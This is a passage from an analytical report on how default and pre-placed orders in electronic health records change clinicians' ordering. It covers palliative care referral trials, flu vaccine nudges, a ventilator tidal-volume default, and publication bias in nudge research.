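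Clinicians at Hershey certainly noticed the platelet box some of the time, because when it was checked by default, they unchecked it for 41 percent of transfusions. Goldin and Reck's method counts only the decisions that reveal a preference, which here are the 7 percent in which clinicians would order the test under either default and the 41 percent in which they would decline it under either. Clinicians wanted the test in about 15 percent of these decisions. If those who followed the default felt the same way, the unchecked box was much closer to what clinicians wanted. But those who followed the default may be the ones who had no opinion or weren't paying attention.

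Clinicians at Hershey may have been indifferent to the tests, since there was no guideline on whether patients needed them. But some did care, and they got the hospital to change the box for everyone. They may not have been the ones who signed the orders. A resident ordering platelets has little reason to think about infections that cancer ward staff will have to deal with days later.

The best direct evidence that doctors review order sets more carefully when more is at stake is an experiment in *Better Medicine by Default* (Ansher, Ariely and colleagues, 2014). It gave 45 residents three written cases and randomly assigned them order sets with the options either checked or unchecked. Residents with checked boxes ordered more things the patient didn't need, while those with unchecked boxes left out more things the patient did need. But the default seemed to affect only the less serious errors.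 According to the Center for Advanced Hindsight's summary of the experiment, doctors overrode wrong defaults when a mistake would have had extreme consequences, and often let them stand when the risk was low.

This supports the effort explanation, but it is only partly reassuring. The residents had three cases and knew that researchers would examine their answers, while a resident on a night shift may have a dozen patients and phone calls to answer. With 45 participants and few serious errors to compare, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on dangerous orders. Starch in Bristol may not be a counterexample, even though kidney failure is a severe harm, because doctors still disagreed about that risk in 2009 and many may have thought the choice of fluid was minor.

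Researchers could test whether doctors accept defaults out of indifference or inattention by looking at which patients get the extra tests. If doctors are reading the orders, the extra tests should go mostly to borderline patients. If they aren't, the tests should be spread evenly among patients who need them and patients who don't.

In 2015, one hospital removed telemetry from an admission order set. Reviewers read the charts of 100 patients who then went without monitoring. None had a condition for which cardiology guidelines clearly call for telemetry, though four had one for which it might have helped. Among patients who did get telemetry, the share with a good reason for it rose from 46 to 72 percent. Doctors apparently still ordered it for the patients who needed it. However, the hospital had also introduced teaching, feedback, financial incentives and a daily reminder to discuss telemetry,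 any of which could have made doctors more careful than the new order set alone would have.

Few studies of order sets measured how patients fared. *The Impact of Changes to an Electronic Admission Order Set* (2020) did so in intensive care, and found that prescribing changed but the clinical outcomes it measured did not. The orders may have made little difference to patients, or the differences may have been too small for the study to detect. At Hershey, the checked box led to about 660 extra orders for platelet counts in three months. Olson and colleagues did not report how many of the results changed a patient's treatment, or whether any of the feared infections occurred.

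## Orders the system places in advance: palliative care and flu vaccines

With an opt-out order, the clinician's only part is to object. Two randomized trials used this design for palliative care, the specialty that treats the symptoms and stress of serious illness, often alongside treatment for the illness itself. In both, clinicians let about nine in ten orders stand, but only 43.9 percent of the patients saw a palliative care specialist. (The identical percentage is a coincidence.)

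### Default consultations in eleven hospitals

*Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a stepped-wedge trial in 11 US hospitals from March 2016 to November 2018. The hospitals were in eight states and belonged to Ascension, a large nonprofit system, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study Describes Benefits of Ordering Palliative Care in EHR by Default* (2024). The patients were 65 or older and had dementia, kidney failure or advanced chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). At first, clinicians ordered palliative care consultations when they saw fit. The hospitals then switched, in random order, to software that ordered a consultation for each eligible patient unless a clinician canceled it.

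The trial enrolled 34,239 patients, and the main analysis covered the 24,065 who stayed at least 72 hours. Under usual care, 16.6 percent of patients had a consultation, compared with 43.9 percent with the default. Consultations also came sooner with the default, an average of 3.4 days after admission instead of 4.6.

| Outcome | Default order compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
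| Palliative care consultation | Odds 5.17 times as high | 4.59 to 5.81 |
| Do-not-resuscitate order at discharge | Odds 1.40 times as high | 1.21 to 1.63 |
| Discharge to hospice | Odds 1.30 times as high | 1.07 to 1.57 |
| Death in the hospital | Odds 0.86 times as high | 0.68 to 1.08 |
| Median length of stay | 0.5% shorter | 3.5% shorter to 2.5% longer |

These estimates are adjusted, while the raw percentages give an odds ratio for consultation of about 3.9. Adjustment made the effect larger, so a general trend toward more palliative care probably doesn't explain it.

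The default did not change length of stay, the trial's main outcome. The clearest changes in care were more do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell staff not to try to restart a patient's heart, and more discharges to hospice, which provides comfort care near the end of life. In *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care*, Penn's announcement of the results, Raeke (2024) interprets the hospice figures as a sign of better and more patient-centered care. That is plausible, because a consultation gives patients a chance to explain what they want, but the figures alone don't show that the patients wanted hospice.

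### Why uncanceled orders led to no consultation

Clinicians canceled the default order for fewer than 10 percent of the patients who had one, according to Raeke. If nearly all eligible patients had one, then at least 46 of every 100 did not receive a consultation even though no one canceled the order.

A hospital laboratory can handle many extra blood tests, but a consultation takes up a specialist's time. Every hospital in the trial already had a palliative care program, and the researchers neither encouraged nor prevented hiring. To see 90 percent of these patients instead of 16.6 percent, the specialists would have needed to do more than five times as many consultations, but they did about 2.6 times as many. Raeke says the shortfall "may be due to limited staff resources or other factors".

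Time was probably one of those other factors. The median stay was about five days, according to Penn LDI, so a specialist running a few days behind would have found that some patients had gone home. Some patients and families may also have declined.

The missing consultations might explain why the default didn't shorten hospital stays. In a secondary analysis that the researchers had planned in advance, the default shortened the median stay by 9.6 percent among patients who had a consultation only because of it. These patients are the followers, about 27 percent of the total, so a 9.6 percent reduction for them implies a reduction of roughly 2.6 percent overall:

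0.27 × 9.6% ≈ 2.6%

This is well above the trial's overall estimate of 0.5 percent, though within its confidence interval. The calculation is rough because medians don't combine this neatly. Analyses of this kind usually also assume that the order affected a patient's stay only by producing a consultation. The 9.6 percent is therefore not an established benefit, though it is a reason to run another trial.

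The National Institute on Aging, which helped fund the research, suggests testing default orders together with more palliative care staff. The Penn researchers have instead designed a trial of training and prompting patients' regular hospital teams to provide palliative care themselves. Veeva's *A pragmatic trial of an active choice nudge for generalist or specialist palliative care* describes another trial, in six Penn hospitals, in which the EHR prompts clinicians to either provide the care themselves or call in a specialist.

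### A scoring algorithm in Tennessee

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of default referrals at 15 clinics of Tennessee Oncology, a network that treats an estimated 37 percent of the state's cancer patients. The researchers randomly assigned seven clinics to the default and eight to usual care. The 562 patients had stage III or IV lung cancer or a digestive cancer other than colorectal cancer.

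The algorithm that chose the patients simply added up points from the EHR, although Healio's *AI-driven algorithm yields ‘practical, scalable framework’ to increase palliative care use* (2024) calls it AI-driven. A patient got one point for each of several conditions, including COPD, heart failure, dementia and cancer that had spread to the bones. Being under 40 or over 70 added a point, as did a poor score for distress, depression or everyday functioning. Each emergency visit or hospital stay in the previous 12 weeks added two points.

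Patients with stage IV cancer needed one point to qualify, and those with stage III needed two. For example, a 75-year-old man with stage III esophageal cancer and COPD would have qualified, with one point for his age and one for COPD.

Parikh and colleagues adapted the criteria from national guidelines to fit the data the EHR could supply. They left out pain scores because clinic staff found them unreliable, and most other symptoms because patients reported them on a separate computer system. The score therefore included little about how patients felt, although relieving symptoms is a large part of palliative care.

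The process ran every week:

1. On Sunday, the algorithm scored patients who had appointments in the coming week.
2. A member of the research staff checked the charts of those who qualified.
3. At the clinics with the default, the patient's oncologist or another clinician on the case got an inbox message listing the reasons for the referral. A clinician who agreed had "no need to reply". One who objected had to reply within 48 hours and was asked for a reason, which is a form of accountable justification.
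4. If no objection came, a nurse phoned the patient, explained palliative care from a script and offered a visit.

Doctors at all 15 clinics could also refer patients themselves, and for two years the network had been sending them reports comparing their referral rates with their colleagues'. Because both groups received these reports, the reports can't explain the difference between the groups.

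| Stage, at clinics with the default | Patients | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for a default referral | 296 | |
| Clinician did not object | 265 | 89.5% |
| Patient agreed to a visit | 166 | 62.6% |
| Patient completed a visit within 12 weeks | 130 | 78% |

The last figure may include a few patients whose doctors referred them independently. Overall, 43.9 percent of patients at these clinics completed a visit, compared with 8.3 percent (22 of 266) at the usual-care clinics. After adjustment, the odds were 8.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 14.6). Healio's report of an earlier conference presentation gives higher rates, 46.6 and 11.3 percent, with almost the same difference between them.

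Patients stopped 99 referrals, while doctors stopped 31. Unlike the hospital patients in Courtright's trial, these patients each got a phone call in which they could say no. One declined because the oncologist hadn't mentioned palliative care and the patient wanted to talk to the oncologist first.

Staffing was less of an obstacle than in the hospitals. The network's palliative care director had made sure in advance that there was room for the extra patients, and the trial added only about 100. Parikh told The ASCO Post, a cancer news publication, that specialists saw most patients within two weeks and that video appointments had helped.

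The default may also have narrowed a racial gap, as the longer statin prescriptions did. Under usual care, 9.4 percent of non-Hispanic White patients completed a visit, compared with 3.9 percent of all others. With the default, the rates were 41.3 and 53.0 percent. The difference in the default's effect between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance in the main analysis (p = 0.06), and the "other" group included people whose race or ethnicity the clinics hadn't recorded. Parikh told The ASCO Post that an algorithm avoids doctors' assumptions about which patients would want palliative care.

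### Treatment near death and quality of life

During the 24 weeks of follow-up, 179 patients died, in similar proportions in both groups. Guidelines discourage giving cancer drugs in the last days of life, when they are unlikely to help. Among patients who died, 6.5 percent (6 of 92) at the clinics with the default received chemotherapy, immunotherapy or targeted drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 16.1 percent (14 of 87) under usual care. The relative difference is large, but it is based on 20 patients, the p-value was 0.05, and Parikh and colleagues classed the result as exploratory. The share of patients who entered hospice only in their last three days did not change significantly.

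Quality of life did not improve. After 24 weeks, the adjusted score for patients at the clinics with the default was half a point lower on a 56-point scale, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.68). They also felt no more "heard and understood" than the other patients.

Parikh told The ASCO Post that he blames the measurement, since earlier and more tightly controlled trials did find benefits. The measurement was weak, partly because only 78 patients completed a survey at 24 weeks. At the clinics with the default, the researchers surveyed only patients who had completed a palliative care visit, while at the usual-care clinics they surveyed a random sample. Patients who complete a visit may differ from others, for instance by having worse symptoms, so random assignment no longer guaranteed a fair comparison.

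These patients may also have received less care than those in the earlier trials. They typically had about three visits, while some patients in the earlier trials had up to six. Any benefit from a default referral depends on the care that follows the first appointment.

### The check before the doctor

The staff member who checked the charts removed patients who had died, entered hospice, been assigned to the wrong clinic or already booked a palliative care visit. She also removed patients who had qualified only because the algorithm counted at least one risk factor that their chart showed to be absent. Parikh told Healio that the algorithms were "still inaccurate some percentage of the time".

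The oncologists therefore saw the algorithm's list only after a person had corrected it, so the 89.5 percent describes their response to the corrected list.

To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose the staff member had removed 74 wrongly scored patients (an invented number), or one for every four who stayed in. Without her, the doctors would have received 370 notices instead of 296. They would have objected to 105 patients (28 percent) if they had caught every error, and to the same 31 patients (8 percent) if they had caught none. Because the trial never tested whether the doctors would notice a wrong score, the observed rate of 10.5 percent is compatible with either.

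The difference would matter to a clinic that copied the design but skipped the chart review to save money. Its opt-out rate might be as low as the one in Tennessee even while its nurses phoned patients who didn't qualify, or the families of patients who had died.

### What a low opt-out rate can show

Researchers in both trials took the low rate of objections as a sign that clinicians accepted the default. Courtright, in Penn's announcement, called the strategy "generally acceptable to clinicians", and the National Institute on Aging drew the same conclusion from the rate of cancellations. Parikh and colleagues called their opt-out rate a promising sign of acceptability. They wrote that 10.5 percent of clinicians opted out, but the figure is a share of patients, so a few clinicians could account for most of the opt-outs.

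A doctor who doesn't cancel an order may have read the notice and agreed, but she may also have had no strong view or not opened her inbox in time. She could reasonably have left the decision to the patient, who was going to get a phone call anyway. In Tennessee, the sample message carried the names of the network's president and chief medical officer, which might discourage an employee from objecting. Similarly, clinicians dismiss most of the safety warnings that interrupt their orders, and those dismissals aren't good evidence that they considered each warning and found it wrong.

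The objections show that some doctors did read the notices. The most common reason, given for 12 patients, was that the patient was too well to need palliative care. One had no sign of active cancer after more than ten years on a targeted drug, and another had been free of visible disease for seven years on an immunotherapy. Two other patients were already getting palliative care elsewhere. The algorithm could not recognize most of these situations. Patients whose doctors objected had almost the same average score as the others (2.9 versus 3.1), which suggests that the doctors were using information the score left out.

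We can't tell how many similar patients were among the 265 whose doctors did not reply. Some probably were, since Healio reports that one limitation the investigators listed was unsuitable referrals of patients with few symptoms or stable disease. Healio also reports that clinicians called the algorithm's criteria appropriate in interviews. Those interviews are better evidence of approval than the opt-out rate, because the clinicians had to give an opinion.

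Goldin and Reck's approach helps show how little we can learn from the 89.5 percent figure about what doctors wanted. At the usual-care clinics, 8.3 percent of patients completed a visit. About half of the uncanceled default referrals led to a visit, so if doctors' own referrals led to visits at the same rate, the usual-care doctors referred about 17 percent of their patients. Doctors facing the default objected for 10.5 percent. For the remaining patients, over 70 percent, whether a referral went ahead depended on the default, and we don't know what the doctor wanted.

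Opt-out rates aren't always low. At Hershey, clinicians unchecked the platelet test for 41 percent of transfusions. The low rates for palliative care therefore suggest that few doctors strongly opposed the referrals, but not that doctors would have caught a bad one. A clinic could test this by recording whether doctors opened each notice and checking whether they objected more often to referrals that an independent reviewer had judged to be wrong.

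### Flu vaccine orders that wait for a signature

BE IMMUNE, a trial at Penn and the University of Washington, instead used pended orders, which need a signature. It ran from September 2023 to February 2024 and covered patients aged 50 and over who were due for a flu vaccine and had an upcoming routine primary care visit.

The trial randomly assigned two-thirds of the clinics to a package of measures and the rest to usual care. Waddell, Mehta and colleagues (2024) describe both in the trial's protocol.

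| | Clinics with the package | Usual-care clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician, at the visit | A vaccine order already drafted, to sign or cancel | A notice in the chart that the vaccine is due |
| Clinician, every month | An email comparing her patients' vaccination rate with her colleagues' | Nothing |
| Patient, before the visit | A text three days ahead that a vaccine is "available" and another the day before that it is "reserved" | The health system's standard messages about the vaccine |

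Residents got the drafted orders but not the monthly emails. Some patients, such as those who had skipped the vaccine the year before, were less likely to get vaccinated. At the clinics with the package, the researchers randomly assigned half of these patients to a two-way text service that answered common concerns.

The University of Washington adapted a standard EHR tool to draft the orders. At Penn, the same tool left out a diagnosis code and an information sheet that the clinics needed, so the researchers used software that imitates a person's keystrokes and mouse clicks. The software chose the standard vaccine for patients under 65 and the high-dose one for everyone else.

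*Nudges to Clinicians and Patients for Influenza Vaccines During Visits* (Mehta, Waddell and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 80,039 patients at 47 clinics. The estimated probability of vaccination at the visit was 31.4 percent with the package and 26.4 percent without it, a difference of 5.1 percentage points (97.5% confidence interval 2.6 to 7.5; figures are rounded). The two-way texts made no difference. Penn Medicine's *‘Nudging’ both patients and providers boosts flu vaccine numbers* (2026) reports that patients were 28 percent more likely to get the vaccine, but that figure is the increase in the odds (odds ratio 1.28). The probability rose by about 19 percent.

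The trial can't show how much of this was due to the pended order, because no clinic got the order without the texts and emails. Even the whole package had an effect of 5 points, far below the 27 and 36 points in the palliative care trials.

The ordering rates help explain the gap. Clinicians ordered the vaccine for 34.7 percent of patients with the package and 27.6 percent without it, according to Contagion's *Multicomponent Nudges Increase Influenza Immunization* (2026). Even with a draft order prepared, clinicians signed no order for about two-thirds of patients. An opt-out order would have gone ahead if the clinician did not respond.

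The vaccine orders for two-thirds of patients went unsigned, but not necessarily because clinicians disapproved. Some patients missed the visit, and others refused the vaccine or had already had it. Inaction is poor evidence of a clinician's opinion, whether the order needed a signature to take effect or a cancellation to stop it.

The package raised ordering by 7.1 points but vaccination by only about 5, so roughly three in ten of the additional orders led to no shot at the visit. Perhaps some clinicians signed the draft order before asking the patient. Amol Navathe, one of the senior researchers, thinks the pending order encouraged doctors to discuss the vaccine. Mehta told Contagion that nudges can help with hesitancy or inertia but typically fail against "active resistance".

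If an order placed in advance mainly helps doctors who are short of time, it should make the most difference to the busiest ones. BE IMMUNE's published results don't settle this, but results from an earlier Penn program, which prompted staff to accept or decline a flu vaccine order, are consistent with it. *Phenotyping physician practice patterns and associations with response to a nudge* grouped doctors by workload. Among the busier doctors, vaccination rose from 42.0 to 51.4 percent at practices with the prompt and from 40.9 to 41.8 percent at the others. Among the less busy doctors, whose vaccination rates were higher to begin with, the prompt made no significant difference.

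## A ventilator default that changed little, and what reviews of the literature find

A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of patients who can't breathe well enough on their own. The amount of air in each breath is called the tidal volume. Low tidal volume ventilation keeps each breath to about 6 milliliters per kilogram of the weight predicted from the patient's height and sex, because larger breaths can injure the lungs.

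In 12 intensive care units at Penn, a default and two other prompts favoring low-volume ventilation made no statistically significant difference to how staff ventilated patients. By contrast, reviews of similar studies report that about three-quarters or more of the interventions worked. Selective publication probably explains some of that success rate, but not the largest effects of defaults.

### Three prompts in twelve units

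The evidence for small breaths is strongest in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure that can follow pneumonia or sepsis. In the protocol for the Penn trial, *Implementing nudges to promote utilization of low tidal volume ventilation (INPUT)*, Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2021) cite a randomized trial in which small breaths cut the death rate among ARDS patients by about 10 percentage points. Fifteen years later, more than a third of ARDS patients were still not getting them. Some clinicians didn't know how to deliver small breaths, and others waited for a firm diagnosis because they worried that patients would be uncomfortable and need more sedation.

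ARDS is hard to diagnose, so the researchers wanted low volumes to be the starting point for almost everyone on a ventilator. The case for low volumes is weaker in patients without ARDS. In a randomized trial of such patients, low volumes neither reduced deaths nor increased sedation.

The researchers tested three prompts. Two appeared on the order screen, and the third in the chart where respiratory therapists, who manage the ventilators, record the settings.

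| Prompt | Who saw it | How it worked | Why the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default order | Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | The software filled in 6 ml/kg, and one click changed it | The recommended volume becomes the easiest to order, even for a clinician who doesn't know it |
| Required reason for ordering | The same clinicians | The software filled in nothing, but a volume above 6.5 ml/kg needed a typed reason | It signals what clinicians should do but leaves them more discretion |
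| Required reason for documenting | Respiratory therapists | Recording a volume above 6.5 ml/kg needed a typed reason, once per therapist for each patient | It reaches the people who run the machine |

Kerlin and colleagues expected that requiring clinicians to give a reason would generally have less effect than a default, but thought the requirement would have more effect if peers could later read the answers. The order screen therefore displayed a notice that the software would save clinicians' answers.

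The researchers paired units with similar numbers of patients and similar existing practice, then randomly assigned one unit in each pair to the default order and the other to the required reason for ordering. A new pair started every three months, and each unit added the therapists' prompt six months after starting its first intervention. Usual care already included some prompting, because some units had software that flagged likely ARDS patients and recommended low volumes on a daily dashboard.

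*Nudging implementation of low tidal volume ventilation* (Kerlin, Harhay and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 4,412 patients treated between February 2021 and May 2023. The main measure was the share of a patient's first 72 hours on the ventilator spent at low volumes. Adjusted estimates ranged from 47.1 to 57.8 percent across the five groups: usual care, each order prompt alone, and each order prompt with the therapists' prompt. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which requires stronger evidence for each one.

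The researchers conclude that the prompts did not increase the use of low volumes, but the trial could have missed a moderate effect. They had planned for 8,000 episodes of ventilation, which would have given them nearly an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-point increase. Precision improves roughly with the square root of the number of patients, so with 4,412 the increase would have had to be larger:

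15 × √(8,000 ÷ 4,412) ≈ 20 points

An effect of 10 points, more than the default achieved in the Bronx opioid trial, could easily have been missed, but an effect as large as the 50 points at Hershey would almost certainly have been detected.

The trial's registry record, as reproduced by Syfrah (2020), lists 7,342 participants, so the main analysis covered about 60 percent of them. The analysis excluded patients whose ventilation another department had ordered before they reached the unit, since nobody treating them would have seen the new order screen. The researchers had expected this to exclude 10 to 30 percent of patients. Other exclusions may also have reduced the number analyzed, but a hospital that puts a default only in its intensive care units will miss some patients.

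### Why the default may have done so little

At Hershey, researchers counted orders for a blood test, and a checked box produced an order as soon as the doctor signed. The Penn trial measured the air patients received over three days. A respiratory therapist sets the ventilator, according to the PAIR Center's *Implementing Nudges to Promote Utilization of Low Tidal Volume Ventilation (INPUT) Study*, a summary by the Penn group that ran the trial. The order might therefore not be carried out, much as many uncanceled palliative care orders never led to a consultation.

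Practice at Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital system based in Utah, shows how much can depend on the therapist. In *Multi-factorial barriers and facilitators to high adherence to lung-protective ventilation*, Knighton, Kean and colleagues (2020) describe a computerized protocol that doctors there could order. The order did not specify a starting volume, so the therapist chose one. If it was too high, the software recommended a lower one, which the therapist could reject by giving a reason. Across 17 units, 42 percent of patients started on low volumes, but the rate in individual units ranged from 21 to 80 percent. Staff interviewed at three units described starting low as standard practice, even though one of those units had a low rate. Knighton and colleagues identified the way doctors and therapists worked together as one of the barriers to adherence.

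Penn's third prompt was meant for therapists, though, and adding it made no significant difference either. Its timing may have weakened it, because therapists saw it while recording a volume that was probably already in use, when typing a reason was easier than changing the ventilator setting.

The first setting may be the one that matters. In the 2020 data that Kerlin and colleagues used to plan the trial, patients spent an average of 45 percent of the time on low volumes, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. This is close to the maximum of about 50 points, which would occur only if every patient spent either all of the time on low volumes or none of it. At least half of the patients therefore spent either less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the time on them, which suggests that staff tended to leave a setting alone once the ventilator was running. If a therapist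 started the ventilator at a higher volume than the order specified, the default would then have had little further chance to help.

Some clinicians may also have disagreed with the default. A prefilled volume helps clinicians who don't know the right number, but it does less for those who think a restless patient without ARDS needs larger breaths and can change the setting with one click. The evidence for patients without ARDS gave them some grounds for changing it.

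COVID-19 was also causing many cases of ARDS during the trial, and interviews with staff suggested that the pandemic had changed how familiar they were with low volumes and how often they used them. *The association between resource availability and knowledge, attitudes, and practice*, a survey of intensive care directors, also found high familiarity and suggests the pandemic as one reason, although more than half of the directors mistook a pressure that staff measure for one that staff set. A default designed to make up for missing knowledge would have less effect if clinicians had already learned about low volumes. But clinicians could still have used low volumes much more, since the median patient spent only 45.7 percent of the time on them.

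Changes in the use of low volumes also varied between units. After interviewing staff, the researchers suggested that less experienced clinicians rely more on such prompts, and that units where doctors and therapists work closely may be better at adopting recommended practices. Both ideas are plausible, but the units averaged fewer than 370 patients each, spread over several phases of the trial, so some would have seemed to improve and others to get worse by chance alone.

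*Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, a review of studies in primary care, reports that none of the studies it covers accounted for how often clinicians used the prompt. Without that information, disappointing results like these could mean either that the design was weak or that staff didn't know about it. At Penn, it would help to know how often clinicians signed the prefilled volume and how often therapists then set it.

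### The default that Bristol set on the machine

Bourdeaux, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing compliance with low tidal volume ventilation in the ICU*, tested a default on the ventilator itself. Their intensive care unit in Bristol, England, had six newer ventilators and six older ones. They set the newer ones to start at a tidal volume of 6 ml/kg, which the machine calculated after staff entered the patient's height. The older ones couldn't do this and started at the factory setting of 520 ml. Nurses gave each patient the next available machine, and staff could change the volume on either type at any time.

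Over the first 20 hours, the average volume was 6.10 ml/kg for the 125 patients on the newer ventilators and 6.47 ml/kg for the 182 on the older ones. For a patient with a predicted weight of 70 kilograms, the difference is about 26 milliliters per breath. It was present from the start and lasted all 20 hours.

| | Penn | Bristol |
|---|---|---|
| Where the default was | On the order screen | On the ventilator |
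| What happened if nobody changed it | A therapist still had to set the ventilator | The ventilator delivered the low volume |
| Size | 12 units, 4,412 patients | 1 unit, 307 patients |
| What decided who got the default | Random assignment of units and start dates | Which ventilator was free |
| Main measure | Share of the first 72 hours at low volumes | Average volume over the first 20 hours |
| Result | No significant difference | 0.37 ml/kg lower with the default |

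Penn's trial was larger and better designed. In Bristol, nurses might have preferred the newer ventilators for certain patients, and readers can't check whether patients on the two kinds were alike because Bourdeaux and colleagues described them only as a single group. The improvement in Bristol was also small. Even on the older ventilators, the average volume would just have met Penn's threshold of 6.5 ml/kg, perhaps because large wall screens already warned staff about high volumes. Bourdeaux and colleagues did not compare the two groups' outcomes.

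Still, the location of the default could explain why the results differed, and some other evidence fits. Sant'Anna and colleagues found two ventilation studies for their review, the one in Bristol and one of patients under general anesthesia. Both changed the default on the machine and reported a significant improvement, although the anesthesia study also emailed feedback to staff. *Respiratory Therapist-Driven Mechanical Ventilation Protocol Is Associated With Increased Lung Protective Ventilation* describes an academic hospital in the Midwest that gave therapists their own protocol. That study compared patients before and after the change over nine years, so a gradual trend may have contributed to the increase in lung-protective ventilation. A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning units to a default on the order or on the machine.

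### What the reviews count as success

Four reviews of attempts to change clinicians' behavior give a much more favorable impression than the Penn trial does. This report has already mentioned three of them, and the fourth is *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* by Wang and Groene (2020). The reviews cover many interventions besides defaults, such as reminders and comparisons with colleagues.

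| Review | Studies | Interventions that worked | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last and colleagues | 39 | 73% | 33% of studies had minimal risk of bias |
| *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* | 18 | 79% (19 of 24) | One study had a low risk of bias |
| Sant'Anna and colleagues | 30 | 84% | Nine studies had no control group |
| Wang and Groene | 17 | Most | Seven studies rated strong, six moderate and four weak |

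The 73 percent figure comes from Penn LDI, whose summary puts defaults among the most effective designs in Last's review. Wang and Groene also found that changing defaults was consistently effective. In the hospital review (the second in the table), all nine default changes worked.

An intervention counted as a success in these reviews may have had only a limited effect. The hospital review counts an intervention as an improvement if it moved care in the direction its designers wanted. Its nine successful defaults include Penn's default of 10 opioid tablets, which did not significantly change the average prescription.

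Last and colleagues judged a type of intervention effective if more than half of its results were statistically significant. They used this method because the studies measured things too different to average meaningfully, but they advise caution about it. Counting significant results doesn't show how large an effect is, and it counts a small study that missed a real effect against the intervention.

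Wang and Groene count active choice as a type of default. In one trial of active choice, Penn sent doctors a list of patients eligible for statins and asked them to decide whether to prescribe one to each patient. The estimated increase in prescribing was 4.1 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 13.1, so the intervention may have had no effect.

The reviews also overlap, so their agreement counts for less than if each had examined different studies. For example, both Sant'Anna's review and the hospital review include the study of the antiseptic mouthwash that Bristol added to its prescribing template.

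Many of the studies behind these percentages had no comparison group. In the Bronx opioid trial, which had one, nearly half of the apparent improvement was due to a background trend. Only one of the 18 studies in the hospital review was a randomized trial. In that trial, showing doctors the prices of laboratory tests did not change how many they ordered.

Weak studies alone don't explain the high success rate, however. When the hospital reviewers removed the studies with a high risk of bias, the share of successful interventions rose to 93 percent (13 of 14). But the only study they rated as low risk did not test a default, and rating published studies for bias does not correct for unpublished ones.

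### Studies that nobody published

A hospital that changes a default and sees no effect may not write it up, and journals may decline to publish the report if it does. Suppose a new default raises ordering by 3 percentage points, and many hospitals test it in small studies with a standard error of 4 points. A result would have to reach about 8 points to be statistically significant. Roughly one hospital in nine would get such a result by chance, and if only those hospitals published, the average published effect would be about 10 points, more than three times the true effect.

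In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) estimated this problem by collecting every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test behavioral designs for governments. The collection covered 126 trials and 23 million people, and it included the failures. The nudges in these trials raised the rate of the desired behavior by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in nudge trials published in academic journals.

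DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Removing that part would reduce the academic average from 8.7 points to about 3.6. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges themselves. One of the units mainly helped cities reword letters and emails, so its results are weak evidence about preset orders. In DellaVigna and Linos (2020), an earlier version of the paper, most people asked to predict the units' results guessed too high, but people who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right, presumably because they had seen many fail.

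A larger collection of studies, published the same year, led to a more heated dispute. Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges and estimated an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect, according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Two groups of critics then used statistical models to correct for missing studies. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, got an average of 0.04, and Szászi and colleagues got approximately zero, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), who also include Bartoš, reached a similar conclusion about another field in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

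In "Meaningless Means", Data Colada objected to the averages on both sides because they pool studies that are too different. Maier and colleagues agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that such variation is an important issue, and both sides had evidence of it. Mertens and colleagues had reported that effects differed significantly by technique and by field. Maier and colleagues found signs of variation in every category except finance, and PsyPost quotes them conceding that "some nudges might be effective" even where the average is not.

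Some defaults in order entry can therefore have large effects even if the average across all nudges is close to zero. Selective publication matters most when effects are small and studies are imprecise. At Hershey, orders for the platelet test rose by 52 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points if we treat the orders as independent. Chance would not produce a rise that large even if thousands of hospitals had tried the same change and only those with the largest increases had published.

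Hospitals where a similar change made no difference may not have published their results. The published cases therefore show how much a default can change ordering, but they aren't a reliable guide to its usual effect. A hospital planning a new default should probably expect a smaller effect than in the best-known examples, particularly if someone other than the person placing the order has to carry it out.

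Trials announced in advance are a better guide, because others can notice if the results never appear. Penn registered its ventilator trial in 2020 and published the protocol in 2021. The results appeared in the registry in October 2024 and in a journal in May 2026, too late for any of the four reviews to include them.

Health systems could also study every case, published or not, as DellaVigna and Linos did. A hospital group could list every default it changed over several years and compare the orders that followed with those at sites that kept the old setting.

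## Warnings that clinicians dismiss: alert override rates

Clinicians keep many of the values and orders that software fills in, but they dismiss most of the warnings it shows. A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it and going ahead with the order as written. In three recent studies, clinicians overrode 37, 60 and 99 percent of alerts. These rates don't show how often clinicians were wrong to override, because many of the warnings were wrong.

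### How an alert appears and how clinicians close it

An interruptive alert stops the clinician's work until she responds, while a passive alert, such as a line of text beside the order, needs no response.

Allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital are interruptive. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares it with the allergies in the patient's record. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, describe three kinds of match that trigger a warning:

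- **Definite.** The drug is the one recorded as the allergen.
- **Probable.** The drug is in the same class as the allergen, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine.
- **Possible.** The drug is in a different class, but the software's database puts it in the same allergy group. The diuretic furosemide and the antibiotic Bactrim are an example.

The order then pauses. The doctor can agree with the warning, or override it and choose a reason from a list, such as "Interaction noted, will take precautions".

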